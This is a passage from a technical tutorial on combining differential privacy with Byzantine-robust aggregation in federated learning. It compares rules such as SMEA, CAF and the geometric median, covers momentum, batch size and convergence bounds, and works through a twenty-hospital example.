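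Multi-Krum averages the best-scoring updates, usually n − f of them. This removes most of the noise, but the four false updates score best, so Multi-Krum always selects them. They make up a quarter of the average and shift it by up to 0.15.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Every update pulls on that point with the same force, however far away it is, so an extreme update has no extra influence. If four hospitals pull in one direction against 16 honest ones, the point settles about 0.12 from the honest mean. The rule doesn't need f, and a server can compute it iteratively in about nd operations per step. Its error also grows with the trace, and Allouah et al. (2023) found that the rule adds a factor of d to the part of the error that privacy and robustness cause together.

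### SMEA

SMEA averages the group of n − f updates whose covariance has the smallest spectral norm, so it depends on the variance in each direction rather than on distances between updates. Four identical false updates hardly affect those distances, but they add a lot of variance in one direction. The limit of 0.29 found earlier for such updates is therefore only half of what Krum allows, and the resulting shift is about 0.07. The only parameter SMEA needs is f.

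The drawback is that the number of groups grows exponentially with f. There are 4,845 groups for 20 clients with f = 4, about 594,000 for 30 clients with f = 6, and 17 trillion for 100 clients with f = 10. Allouah and colleagues give the worst-case computation as the number of groups times d³.

For small federations, SMEA needs less computation than the d³ factor implies. That factor comes from finding an eigenvalue of a d × d matrix, but the non-zero eigenvalues of a group's covariance are the same as those of a much smaller matrix, which the server can build from the inner products between updates. The server computes these products once, then solves only a 16 × 16 eigenvalue problem for each group. This takes around a second per round for the hospitals, so SMEA is practical for them.

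### CAF

CAF, the covariance filter in CafCor, avoids the search through groups by lowering the weights of suspicious updates step by step:

1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the weighted updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is the smallest so far, store this mean.
4. Measure each update's squared distance from the mean along that direction, and divide it by the largest such distance. Multiply the update's weight by one minus this ratio, so that the most extreme update drops to zero.
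5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, then output the stored mean.

The proof uses a property of earlier filters. While the largest variance is well above that of the honest updates, the false updates cause most of it, so step 4 takes at least as much weight from them as from the honest ones. If this held in every pass, the total weight could never fall below n − 2f. But each pass removes at least one update entirely, so the total does fall below n − 2f. The largest variance must therefore have been small in some pass, which for the hospitals means at most 4.4 times the honest variance.

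The resulting robustness coefficient is

κ = 6f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

This is 1.5 times SMEA's, so the error bound for the hospitals rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

Older filters stop once the variance falls below a known limit for honest updates. In private training, the server doesn't know that limit because it depends on how much the clients' data differ. When Allouah and colleagues tested such a filter in 2023, they set the limit to zero, both for this reason and because zero worked best. CAF keeps the best mean it finds, so it needs only f, the number of Byzantine clients.

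CAF uses the power method to find the direction of greatest variance without building the d × d covariance matrix. It starts with a random direction, projects every update onto it, and adds up the updates weighted by their projections. The sum points closer to the direction of greatest variance, and the server repeats the step with this new direction. The total computation is about f · n · d · log d operations.

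Allouah and colleagues timed the rules with 30 clients, f = 3 and 10 million parameters. CAF took 100 times as long as plain averaging, the geometric median 126 times and SMEA 117,000 times.

### One case through the median and CAF

Four honest clients send updates with three parameters, and their true gradient is zero, so the updates consist only of noise:

| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) |
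| B | (1, −1, −1) |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) |

Their mean is zero and their variance is 1 in every direction, so their covariance matrix has spectral norm 1 and trace 3. A fifth client, E, is Byzantine, and f = 1.

**E copies A and sends (1, 1, 1).** In every coordinate, the server receives three values of 1 and two of −1, so the median is (1, 1, 1), an error of length 1.73. CAF starts with the mean of all five updates, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The variance is 1.28 along the diagonal through A and E, and 0.8 perpendicular to it. CAF stores the mean, then lowers the weights of A and E to 0 and those of B, C and D to 0.56 each. Their total, 1.67, is below n − 2f = 3, so CAF outputs the stored mean, with an error of 0.35.

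**E sends (10, 10, 10).** The median is still (1, 1, 1). In CAF's first pass, the mean is (2, 2, 2) and the variance along the diagonal is 48.8. E loses all its weight, while A keeps 0.98 and the others keep 0.91 each. The total weight is 3.73, so CAF makes a second pass. This time the mean is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and the largest variance is 1.04, so this mean replaces the stored one. A's weight then drops to zero, the total falls below 3, and CAF stops with an error of 0.03.

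When E sends (−1, −1, −1), A is the most extreme update, and CAF discards it first even though A is honest. CAF's error is 0.76, still less than half the median's 1.73.

CAF's guarantee limits the error here to √2.67 × 1 = 1.63. The median's error exceeds this bound because E can move all three coordinates at once.

### How the rules compare under noise

The next table gives the shift that the attacks above cause when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. A cleverer attack might cause a larger shift against Krum, Multi-Krum, SMEA or CAF. The last column repeats the calculation for 1,000 clients with the same noise scale.

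| Rule | Guarantee | Must know | Cost grows as | Shift, 20 clients | Shift, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | trace | nothing | nd log n | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean | trace | f | nd log n | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Krum | trace | f | n²d | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Multi-Krum | trace | f | n²d | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Geometric median | trace | nothing | nd per step | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SMEA | spectral norm | f | number of groups | 0.07 | 0.01 (too slow to run) |
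| CAF | spectral norm | f | fnd log d | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With twenty hospitals, every rule except Krum stays within a factor of about three of the best. With 1,000 clients, CAF is more than ten times better than the geometric median, because only the spectral norm of the noise shrinks as honest clients join. The choice of rule therefore matters most in large federations, where SMEA is computationally infeasible.

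### Tests on image data

Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with the other rules by running CafCor with each one. Ten honest clients and 1, 3 or 5 Byzantine clients trained the network of 431,080 parameters for 400 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The noise was central, with ε = 13.7 and δ = 0.0001 at record level. The experiments varied how much the honest clients' data differed. The Byzantine clients used four attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, "a little is enough" and "fall of empires".

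The table covers runs with f = 5 on MNIST and f = 3 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Rule | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| CAF | about 90% on both, nearly the same as without Byzantine clients | close to 80% |
| Multi-Krum | equal to CAF on Fashion-MNIST, much worse on MNIST | much worse than CAF |
| Mean around the median | fairly good on MNIST, poor on Fashion-MNIST | poor on both |
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | the best of the three just above 50% | poor |

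The mean around the median averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate. SMEA matched CAF in the MNIST runs, and the ranking was similar under the other attacks.

These gaps are much larger than the noise calculation predicts for a small federation. Differences between the clients' data probably explain most of them. If only a few clients hold images of a certain digit, most of the gradients for that digit are close to zero, and a median discards the few that are not.

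The comparison is weaker on privacy. An ε of 13.7 allows an outcome to become almost 900,000 times as likely when one record changes. This ε is also the same for every rule, although the rules differ greatly in sensitivity and so need different amounts of central noise to reach the same ε. The test therefore probably ranks the rules at equal noise rather than equal privacy.

SMEA and CAF would do badly if the server matched its noise to their sensitivity. One changed record can make SMEA switch from one group of 16 hospitals to another that differs in four members. This can move the average by 4 × 2/16 = 0.5, which would require noise of about 12 in every coordinate. CAF's output can change abruptly in a similar way when its stored mean comes from a different pass. Both rules suit local or correlated noise, where the clients have already protected their updates and the rule's sensitivity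 does not matter.

A smaller test by Allouah and colleagues in 2023 did use local noise and strong privacy. Seven clients, three of them Byzantine, trained the 69-parameter phishing classifier for 400 rounds. With SMEA, accuracy was about 80% at both ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and about 75% at ε = 0.19, all with δ = 0.0001. The older filter gave similar results.

The theory would not have predicted this. With three of seven clients Byzantine, SMEA's κ is 48, and at ε = 1.14 the bound on the deviation in one round is 2.9, while clipped gradients have norm at most 1. The clients sent momentum, which averages the noise over many rounds and probably accounts for much of the difference.

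### Sending only signs

A different approach limits what any client can send. Zhu and Ling (2022) propose DP-RSA in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*. Each client keeps its own model, and a penalty pulls that model towards the server's. In each round, a client reports only whether the server's value for each parameter is above or below its own. The server moves each parameter by a fixed step for every report it receives.

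The penalty pulls the server's model towards the coordinate-wise median of the clients' models. A Byzantine client can move a parameter by at most one step per round. Each report takes one bit per parameter, about a thirtieth of the usual traffic.

For privacy, a client can send each true sign with probability γ and the opposite sign otherwise. This gives ε = ln(γ/(1 − γ)) and δ = 0 for each sign, so ε = 1.1 if γ is 0.75. If replacing a record changes the signs of k parameters, the privacy loss is k times as large. Alternatively, the client can add Gaussian noise to the difference between the two models before taking signs. The noise must be at least two thirds of the largest entry in that difference, which depends on the private data.

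Zhu and Ling state their ε for a single round of communication, as other work did at the time, and mention that composition could extend the guarantee to the whole run. They also argue that the harm from noise and the harm from Byzantine clients add up in DP-RSA but multiply in gradient aggregation.

A fixed total privacy budget weakens that advantage. Even if each hospital sent only one sign per round, reaching ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 over 100 rounds would limit each round to an ε of about 0.04, so each sign would be correct 51% of the time. If all 16 honest hospitals agree that a parameter should rise, their signs add up to only 16 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.32 steps upwards on average. The four Byzantine hospitals don't randomly flip their signs, so they can push it four steps downwards.

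### Networks without a server

In some federations, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) analyses a method in which every client takes a training step, adds Gaussian noise to its model, sends the result to its neighbours and uses a robust rule to combine the models it receives.

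They describe a rule's "mixing ability" by two numbers. The contraction constant ρ (unrelated to the privacy loss) says how far the rule's output can be from a weighted average of the honest models, relative to the spread of those models. The skewness χ² measures how unequally the honest clients influence one another. For strongly convex losses, the error that remains after many rounds is proportional to

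(ρ² + χ²) · (C² + s²)

where C is the clipping threshold and s the noise level. Clipping adds a separate error if it shortens the gradients. A rule that mixes poorly thus multiplies the effect of the noise, much as κ does with a server.

Ye and colleagues study three rules. The trimmed mean works as before, except that each client always keeps its own model. Self-centred clipping pulls every neighbour's model to within a set distance of the client's own, then averages. Iterative outlier scissor repeatedly discards the neighbour's model furthest from the average of those still trusted. According to their analysis, the median, the geometric median and Krum mix the models too poorly to guarantee that the honest clients' models will agree.

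That guarantee requires ρ to be at most about 0.03 with 16 honest clients. If all twenty hospitals were connected, the proven upper bound on ρ would be about 1.5 for self-centred clipping and 6.7 for the trimmed mean. The analysis identifies the property that matters, but it doesn't guarantee that the models will agree in a federation like this one.

### Matching the rule to the federation

In the table, d matters mainly when it is very small, because the cheap rules lose little with a handful of parameters.

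| Noise placement | Clients n and limit f | Parameters d | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local or correlated | up to about 30 clients, f up to a fifth | any size the noise allows | SMEA | smallest proven error, and few enough groups to check |
| Local or correlated | more than 30 clients, f up to about a quarter | up to tens of millions | CAF | nearly the same guarantee at a manageable cost |
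| Local | any n, f up to a fifth | fewer than about ten | geometric median or trimmed mean | trace and spectral norm are close |
| Local | f above two fifths of n | thousands or more | none | the error bound approaches or exceeds the longest possible gradient |
| Central | any n, f up to about a quarter | any | centred clipping or trimmed mean | low sensitivity, so little noise |
| Split, with an encrypted sum | any n, f up to about a quarter | limited by the cost of encryption | centred clipping, as in DP-BREM+ | works on one update at a time |
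| Local, no server | few Byzantine neighbours per client | any | iterative outlier scissor or self-centred clipping | better mixing than the median or Krum |

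## Choosing the number of rounds, the momentum and the batch size

Every calculation for the twenty hospitals so far has used 100 rounds, but many models need more. Under a fixed privacy budget, the noise scale and the bound on the deviation between the aggregate and the honest mean both grow as √T. Longer training therefore reduces the number of Byzantine clients that can be tolerated, unless the clients smooth out the noise before the server aggregates.

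### Longer training tolerates fewer Byzantine clients

Suppose the server uses SMEA and the hospitals accept a deviation of at most 0.5, which is half the maximum length of a clipped gradient. The next table gives the largest f that meets this limit, calculated with the earlier deviation formula. σ_DP is 0.0048 at 100 rounds and grows in proportion to √T from there.

| Rounds T | Largest tolerable f | Deviation at that f | Deviation with one more |
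|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 1,600 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 6,400 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Each doubling of the rounds costs about one Byzantine hospital. Past about 8,000 rounds, the hospitals could not tolerate even one.

The deviation also does not average out over many rounds, because the Byzantine hospitals can push in the same direction every time. Over 100 rounds, the noise in the honest mean, which has length 0.12 per round, moves the model by about √100 × 0.12 = 1.2 times the learning rate γ. With f = 4, a push of 0.17 per round moves it by 17γ, about fourteen times as far.

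A smaller learning rate doesn't help against the attackers. Halving γ and doubling the number of rounds doesn't change the total effect of the gradient or the attackers on the model. Even if the noise per round stayed the same, only its accumulated effect would shrink, by a factor of √2.

### What client momentum does to the noise

The remedy is to make the honest updates resemble one another more closely before the server compares them. Each client sends its momentum instead of its newest gradient, as in DP-BREM, but computes it from gradients that already contain the privacy noise:

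m_t = β · m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · g̃_t

Here g̃_t is the noisy gradient and m_0 is zero. A larger β gives a longer memory.

Momentum causes no extra privacy loss when clients compute it from gradients that already contain the noise. If a client instead computed momentum from clean gradients and added noise afterwards, one record could still shift every message by up to 2C/m, so every message would need the full noise of 0.0048, and momentum would not average that noise down.

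A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)β^k in the momentum. The noise in different rounds is independent, so its variance in the momentum is σ_DP² times the sum of the squared weights, which is

σ_DP² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

At β = 0.9 the variance falls by a factor of 19 and the standard deviation by a factor of 4.4. At β = 0.99 the factors are 199 and 14. These factors apply after a warm-up of a few times 1/(1 − β) rounds.

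This is consistent with the earlier result that correlating the noise across rounds can't make individual updates less noisy, because that result applies when clients send their current gradients. With momentum, they send a blend of old and new gradients, so the server gets a smoother signal that is partly out of date.

There are two things that momentum does not do. It does not reduce the noise that accumulates in the model, since every noise vector still enters the sum of all the momentum vectors with a total weight close to 1, only spread over many rounds. Nor does it reduce the differences between hospitals. A children's hospital has unusual gradients in every round, and an average of unusual gradients is still unusual. In a lemma from their 2023 work, Allouah and colleagues bound the spread of the honest momentum vectors. The variance of these vectors in the worst direction settles at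 no more than

2(1 − β) · (noise variance in the worst direction) + G_cov²

Only the first term shrinks as β approaches 1. The differences between the hospitals' data, G_cov, remain.

Momentum therefore limits the attackers but does not reduce the noise's total effect on the model. Attackers must stay within a narrower spread of messages to avoid detection, so they can push the model less in each round. At β = 0.96 the noise in each message is seven times smaller, and the deviation bound for f = 4 drops from 0.17 to 0.024. Over 100 rounds the attackers can move the model by at most 2.4γ, only twice as far as the noise does.

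### The lag

The drawback of momentum is that it lags behind the true gradient. The gradients in it are on average β/(1 − β) rounds old, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99, and the model has changed since they were computed.

How much this matters depends on how fast the gradient changes. Let L be the smoothness constant, the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance that the model moves. In one round the model moves by γ times the length of the aggregate, so the lag is at most about

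L · γ · β/(1 − β) · (length of the aggregate)

A larger β gives the momentum a longer memory, so the learning rate has to be smaller to keep the momentum's lag behind the current gradient constant, and a smaller learning rate requires more rounds. Momentum also starts from zero. With β = 0.99, the weights on the gradients add up to only 63% after 100 rounds, so a run of that length would end before the momentum had warmed up.

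### How long the memory should be

With a fixed β, the noise variance in the momentum grows with the number of rounds T, because σ_DP² is proportional to T. If instead 1 − β = c/T for some constant c, this variance is roughly σ_DP² · c/(2T). The factors of T cancel, so the deviation no longer depends on the number of rounds.

The next table repeats the calculation of the largest tolerable f, still with a limit of 0.5.

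| Rounds T | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 1 − 4/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 400 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 800 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 1,600 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 6,400 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The last column is too optimistic because the table includes only the noise. At f = 9, √κ is 9.9, so differences between hospitals of G_cov = 0.05 would use up the whole allowance of 0.5. With G_cov = 0.1, every entry in the last column would drop to seven, because at f = 8 the differences contribute 0.49 and the noise another 0.10, which together exceed the allowance. The entries also hold only if the learning rate is small enough for the lag not to matter.

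Published experiments have used memories of about this length. Allouah and colleagues trained their phishing classifier with β = 0.99, and Guerraoui and colleagues used the same value for the Fashion-MNIST network in their second study. The other two rows come from Allouah and colleagues' comparison of threat models for CafCor.

| Experiment | T | β | T(1 − β) | Batch b | Threshold C | Learning rate |
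|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 69 parameters | 400 | 0.99 | 4 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 79,510 parameters | up to 300 | 0.99 | 3 | 25 to 1,500 | 2 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, CafCor | 30 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 50 | 2.25 | 0.075 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CafCor | 30 | 0.9 | 3 | 100 | 1 | 0.3 |

In all four, the memory 1/(1 − β) is between a fifth and a third of the run. None of these studies was designed to test this ratio, and the tasks are small, so it is only a starting point for tuning.

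The long memory also helps explain why the phishing classifier trained well even though the bound on its deviation in a single round was 2.9. With β = 0.99, that bound falls by a factor of 14, to about 0.2.

### Safe-DSHB

Allouah and colleagues analysed Safe-DSHB (safe distributed stochastic heavy ball) in 2023. Each honest client draws b of its m records at random, clips their gradients, averages them, adds local noise and sends its momentum to the server. The server combines the n vectors with a robust aggregation rule, such as SMEA.

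The convergence theorem covers any rule that satisfies the robust-averaging bound with coefficient κ. It assumes that the honest clients' average loss is L-smooth, that the gradients of a client's records have variance at most σ² around their mean, and that no record's gradient is longer than C, so that clipping never changes anything. All the randomness enters through one quantity:

σ̄² = (σ_b² + dσ_DP²)/(n − f) + 4κ · (σ_b² + 36σ_DP² · (1 + d/(n − f)))

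where σ_b² = 2(1 − b/m)σ²/b is the variance from sampling a batch. The part before the plus sign is the noise left in the honest mean, which would be there without any attacker. The part with κ is the noise that gives the Byzantine clients cover. It disappears if f = 0, because then κ = 0.

The theorem has two cases. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount h in every direction, the expected excess loss after T rounds is at most

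960κG_cov²/h + 115,200 · Lσ̄²/(h²T) + 115,200 · L²E₀/(h²T²)

where E₀ is the excess loss of the starting model. The same bound covers some non-convex losses that satisfy a weaker condition (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). For other non-convex losses, the theorem bounds the expected squared length of the true gradient by

480κG_cov² + 1,247 · √(LE₀) · σ̄/√T + 270 · LE₀/T

This holds for a model picked at random from all the rounds, not for the last one.

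In both cases, the momentum coefficient β depends on the learning rate γ through 1 − β = 24Lγ. By the lag formula, the momentum then lags the true gradient by at most about 1/24 of the length of the aggregate. In the strongly convex case the learning rate falls over time, so β starts at zero and rises towards 1.

The proof uses a weighted sum of the excess loss, the squared lag of the average momentum and the spread of the honest momentum vectors. With suitable weights, this sum shrinks from round to round until only the error terms above remain. A larger β reduces the spread but increases the lag, and a smaller learning rate reduces the lag.

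### Why more rounds stop helping

Without privacy, σ̄² does not depend on T, and its term in the strongly convex bound vanishes as 1/T. With a fixed privacy budget, the noise variance is itself proportional to T. For clients that use all their records, the closed formula for the noise gives

σ̄²/T = (8C² ln(1/δ)/(m²ε²)) · (d/(n − f) + 144κ · (1 + d/(n − f)))

T cancels in this quantity, and therefore also in the non-convex bound, which contains its square root. When the noise scale is proportional to √T, extra rounds shrink only the last term of each bound, which contains the error of the starting model.

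Allouah and colleagues conclude that after many rounds, with SMEA and a strongly convex loss, the remaining error is of the order of

d ln(1/δ)/(nm²ε²) + (f/n) · ln(1/δ)/(m²ε²) + (f/n) · G²

where G is the heterogeneity summed over all directions. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for any algorithm.

This requires the 1/T rate. According to Allouah and colleagues, an earlier analysis of robust training by Data and Diggavi, which did not include privacy, left a permanent error proportional to σ̄². With privacy noise, that bound would get worse with every extra round. Allouah and colleagues credit momentum with removing this error.

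Because of the cancellation, too many rounds also do less harm than the first table suggests, provided that β and the learning rate change with T. If the hospitals quadruple the rounds but keep the old β and learning rate, the noise in each update doubles and nothing offsets it.

### The constants are not predictions

For the hospitals at T = 100 and f = 4, the noise in the honest mean contributes 0.0144 to σ̄². The term with κ, which represents the interaction between noise and attackers, contributes 3.69, or 256 times as much. Most of that factor comes from the crude constant 36. With the random-matrix estimate used earlier, the term with κ falls to 0.11.

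If L and h are both 1 and gradients have length at most 1, the starting model has an excess loss of at most 0.5. The theorem's noise term alone is about 4,300, or about 140 with the better estimate. A bound this far above the starting loss does not show whether the hospitals' model will be any good.

The learning rates in the theorem are similarly conservative. The phishing experiment used γ = 1 and β = 0.99, which satisfy 1 − β = 24Lγ only if L is about 0.0004, but a logistic loss with an intercept has an L of at least 0.25. Training still worked, which suggests that the rule connecting β and γ is much stricter than necessary.

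Designers can use the theorem to see how the terms scale. Doubling either the number of records per client or ε cuts the noise terms in the strongly convex bound by a factor of four, but does not reduce the term with G_cov.

### What the batch size does

Batch size matters mainly because it changes how much privacy noise the client must add. Larger batches also reduce sampling noise in the gradients, as in ordinary training, but this benefit is tiny once privacy noise is added. For a hospital with batches of 100, the sampling variance σ_b² is at most 0.02, whereas the privacy noise adds about 3.6 to the variance summed over all coordinates.

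Guerraoui and colleagues studied this with privacy counted per round. In their second study, the squared gradient length that training can reach is limited by

k_F² · (8C²d · ln(1.25b/(mδ)) · (1/(m(e^ε − 1)) + 1/b)² + v²)

v² is the variance of the records' gradients. The constant k_F depends on the aggregation rule and is √8 · f/(n − f) for minimum-diameter averaging (the inverse of the constant k in the variance-to-norm condition). A larger batch reduces this limit if clients add noise and f is above zero. If f = 0, k_F is zero and the limit vanishes for any batch size. If the clients add no noise, only k_F² · v² remains, which does not depend on the batch size b. The bound thus predicts that batch size matters much more with both noise and robust aggregation than with either alone.

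The v² term is crude, since the sampling variance of a batch average actually shrinks as b grows. But the experiments agree with the prediction. Batch size had little effect without noise, while clients facing both noise and attacks needed the roughly twentyfold larger batches mentioned earlier. Under the weaker of the two attacks, with 3 of 15 clients Byzantine and ε = 0.2 per round, neither batch size nor the choice of aggregation rule mattered much.

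The formula also indicates that larger batches stop helping once b is well above m(e^ε − 1), because the 1/b term is then negligible. For the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST and ε = 0.05 per round, m(e^ε − 1) is about 3,000, twice the largest batch in the experiments. This fits the finding that accuracy in the hardest setting was still improving at a batch size of 1,500.

With a total budget for the whole run, the limit comes from the noise floor. The noise stops depending on the batch size once b reaches roughly

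b = mε/√(T ln(1/δ))

For the hospitals, this batch size is about 590 records at 100 rounds, 290 at 400 and 150 at 1,600. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the underlying condition has an unspecified constant. With a smaller batch, the client adds noise for privacy that it does not need. At 100 rounds and b = 100, the hospitals need a noise scale of 0.019, and the deviation bound for f = 4 rises from 0.17 to 0.66.

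With small batches, the noise at the floor hardly grows with T, so more rounds keep reducing the noise term. For b = 100 this continues until about 3,500 rounds, when the error has only fallen to roughly the level that full batches reach from the start.

### Dropping the assumption of bounded gradients

The theorem for Safe-DSHB assumes that every gradient has norm at most C. Islamov and colleagues object that this fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit as the model moves away from the minimum. The same is true of every strongly convex loss, so the theorem's strongly convex case can only apply while the models stay in a bounded region. Real clients clip their gradients instead, but clipping biases the updates, and the theorem doesn't cover that bias.

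Their algorithm, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, clips the difference between the client's momentum and a reference that follows it. This is similar to what the server does in DP-BREM, but here each client has its own reference and adds its own noise. One round works as follows:

1. The client computes a gradient on a batch and updates its momentum, without noise or clipping.
2. It subtracts its private reference vector from the momentum and clips the difference to length τ.
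3. It adds Gaussian noise to the clipped difference and sends the result.
4. It moves its reference towards the momentum by a small fraction β̂ of the clipped difference.
5. The server keeps a running record for each client and adds β̂ times the noisy message to it.
6. The server applies a robust rule to the n records and updates the model.

Ordinary clipping with a threshold of 1 would shorten a gradient of length 5 by four fifths in every round. Here the reference catches up with the momentum, so the differences between them shrink and clipping eventually stops distorting them. With τ = 1 and β̂ = 0.01, a reference that starts at zero needs about 400 rounds to get within 1 of a constant gradient of length 5.

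The algorithm needs two kinds of momentum because it has two sources of noise, batch sampling and privacy. Client momentum smooths the noise from batch sampling, and related methods without it provably fail to reach arbitrary accuracy. The server's records accumulate the privacy noise from every message, and a small β̂ limits the total. In the analysis, β̂ is proportional to 1/T, so each record's memory again spans a fixed fraction of the rounds.

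Islamov and colleagues assume only that the loss is smooth and that the batch gradients have no heavy tails. They need a limit on the differences between clients only at the starting point, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than on average. The bound on the average squared gradient length is proportional to R + R^(2/3), apart from logarithms, with

R = √d/(√(n − f) · ε) + √κ · √d/ε + √κ

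The terms are the errors from privacy, from privacy and robustness together, and from robustness. The threshold τ and the number of rounds T have cancelled. Here κ is the coefficient in the weaker form of the robust-averaging bound, which uses the trace. With this form, the joint term is √κ · √(n − f) times as large as the privacy term. For the hospitals, that is 5.3 times if κ is 1.78, as in the earlier calculation with the trace.

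The weaker assumptions come at a considerable price. R does not contain m, because the algorithm limits the length of a whole message and not the influence of one record. The hospitals would have to add the same noise with 10,000 records each as with ten. By the formula in the experiments,

σ = τ · √(T ln(1/δ))/ε

the noise scale would be 17 for τ = 1, about 3,500 times as much as Safe-DSHB needs. The privacy term of R alone is 12.5. A smaller τ reduces the noise, but it also slows the reference down, and τ does not appear in R at all.

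The factor in front of R + R^(2/3) in the last term contains the excess loss of the starting model, so the robustness error does not vanish even if all clients have identical data. For training without privacy noise, the same work proves a separate bound that does vanish in that case.

### Results on MNIST

Islamov and colleagues compared their algorithm with Safe-DSHB and with a simpler method that clips, adds noise and aggregates robustly but has no momentum. Twenty honest clients shared the MNIST images equally and trained either a convolutional or a plain feed-forward network. The nominal ε ranged from 3 to 23, with δ = 0.0004. In the report's notation, clients used β = 0.9 in both momentum methods. The server replaced each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, then took the coordinate-wise median.

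| Setting | Result for the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Byzantine clients send −10 times the honest average | matches or beats both baselines in every configuration |
| Label flipping, 25 clients | usually the best, often by a wide margin, though every method loses accuracy as Byzantine clients are added |
| Label flipping with random batches and per-record clipping, ε from 0.1 to 3 | slightly behind both baselines at ε = 0.1 in most cases, clearly ahead on the feed-forward network at ε = 0.3 and above with 10 Byzantine clients |
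| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), convolutional network | no significant difference |

The last two rows use a modified version that clips each record's gradient and adds noise before computing the momentum, much as Safe-DSHB does. This modified version has no convergence proof.

The first two rows favour the new algorithm in one respect, because Islamov and colleagues changed Safe-DSHB to match the theory, clipping the gradient of the whole batch. This removes Safe-DSHB's main advantage, which is that its sensitivity shrinks as the batch grows. When they restored per-record clipping, the gap mostly narrowed.

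The stated privacy is also too optimistic. Two messages clipped to length τ can differ by 2τ. With that sensitivity and the noise formula above, the exact condition gives an ε of about 9 for the runs labelled ε = 3. Every method also went through the same search over 5 learning rates and 6 clipping thresholds on the private data. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the stated ε covers only a single run. The results are encouraging evidence that clipping differences helps at a given noise level, but little evidence about accuracy under strong privacy.

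For organisations with thousands of records each, Safe-DSHB with per-record clipping remains the better choice, because its noise shrinks as 1/m. Clipping the differences is more attractive for client-level privacy, where the noise does not shrink as 1/m anyway.

### An order for the choices

The settings depend on one another, but mostly in one direction, so choosing them in the following order avoids repeatedly revising earlier choices. All tuning should use public or synthetic data, since trial runs on private data would use up the privacy budget.

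1. **Start with f and the differences between clients.** Compute √κ · G_cov for the chosen f. Nothing in the later steps reduces this part of the deviation, so if it is already too large, the federation has to lower f.
2. **Choose the clipping threshold C.** Look at the lengths of the records' gradients and lower C until it shortens a sizeable share of them. As long as most gradients are shorter than C, lowering it cuts the noise at little cost. Once nearly all are longer, a lower C shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.
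3. **Find the number of rounds T.** Train without privacy noise, with β = 1 − 4/T and a matching learning rate, and see how many rounds it takes for the loss to level off. Use that number and no more. If the loss swings up and down, reduce the learning rate before reducing β.
4. **Choose the batch size b.** Use all the records in every round if the clients can afford the computation. Otherwise keep b above mε/√(T ln(1/δ)).
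5. **Set the noise for this T and b with a privacy accountant,** then compute the deviation bound, with the noise reduced by the factor √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

With f = 4, G_cov = 0.1, C = 1, T = 100 and full batches, the hospitals would use β = 0.96. Differences between their data then contribute 0.13 to the deviation bound and the noise contributes 0.02. If the model needed 400 rounds, they would raise β to 0.99, and both contributions would stay the same.

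## Judging whether privacy, robustness and accuracy can be had together

Careful choices of rounds, momentum and batch size reduce the error of private, robust training, but they can't remove it. Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with local noise, some training error remains whatever algorithm the clients and the server use and however long they train. On some datasets, the excess loss on the honest clients' records is at least of the order of

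d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the error scales but does not predict its size. The first term is the error due to privacy alone, and it remains even if every client is honest. The last term is the error due to robustness alone, which no choice of ε can reduce. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both.

### Where the three terms come from

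The privacy term comes from the case where all n clients hold copies of the same dataset. The algorithm then queries this dataset n times with a budget of ε each time, for a total budget of about ε√n. Any private estimate of the average of m records with budget ε′ has a squared error at least on the order of d/(ε′²m²). Substituting ε√n for ε′ gives d/(ε²nm²).

The robustness term comes from two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose 16 hospitals hold only copies of a record x and the other four hold only copies of −x. If those four are Byzantine, the right answer is x. But those four could instead be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while four of the other 16 are Byzantine. The honest average is then (12x − 4x)/16 = x/2. The server receives the same data either way, so its best answer is the midpoint, 3x/4, which is off by a quarter of x in both cases. In general, this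 argument gives a squared error of at least fG²/(16(n − 2f)).

The derivation of the middle term gives client 1 real records, each equal to +1 or −1, and gives the other clients invented datasets. Of these other clients, f hold only −1 and n − f − 1 hold only +1. Because the invented datasets contain no secrets, the algorithm's output is still (ε, δ)-private for client 1.

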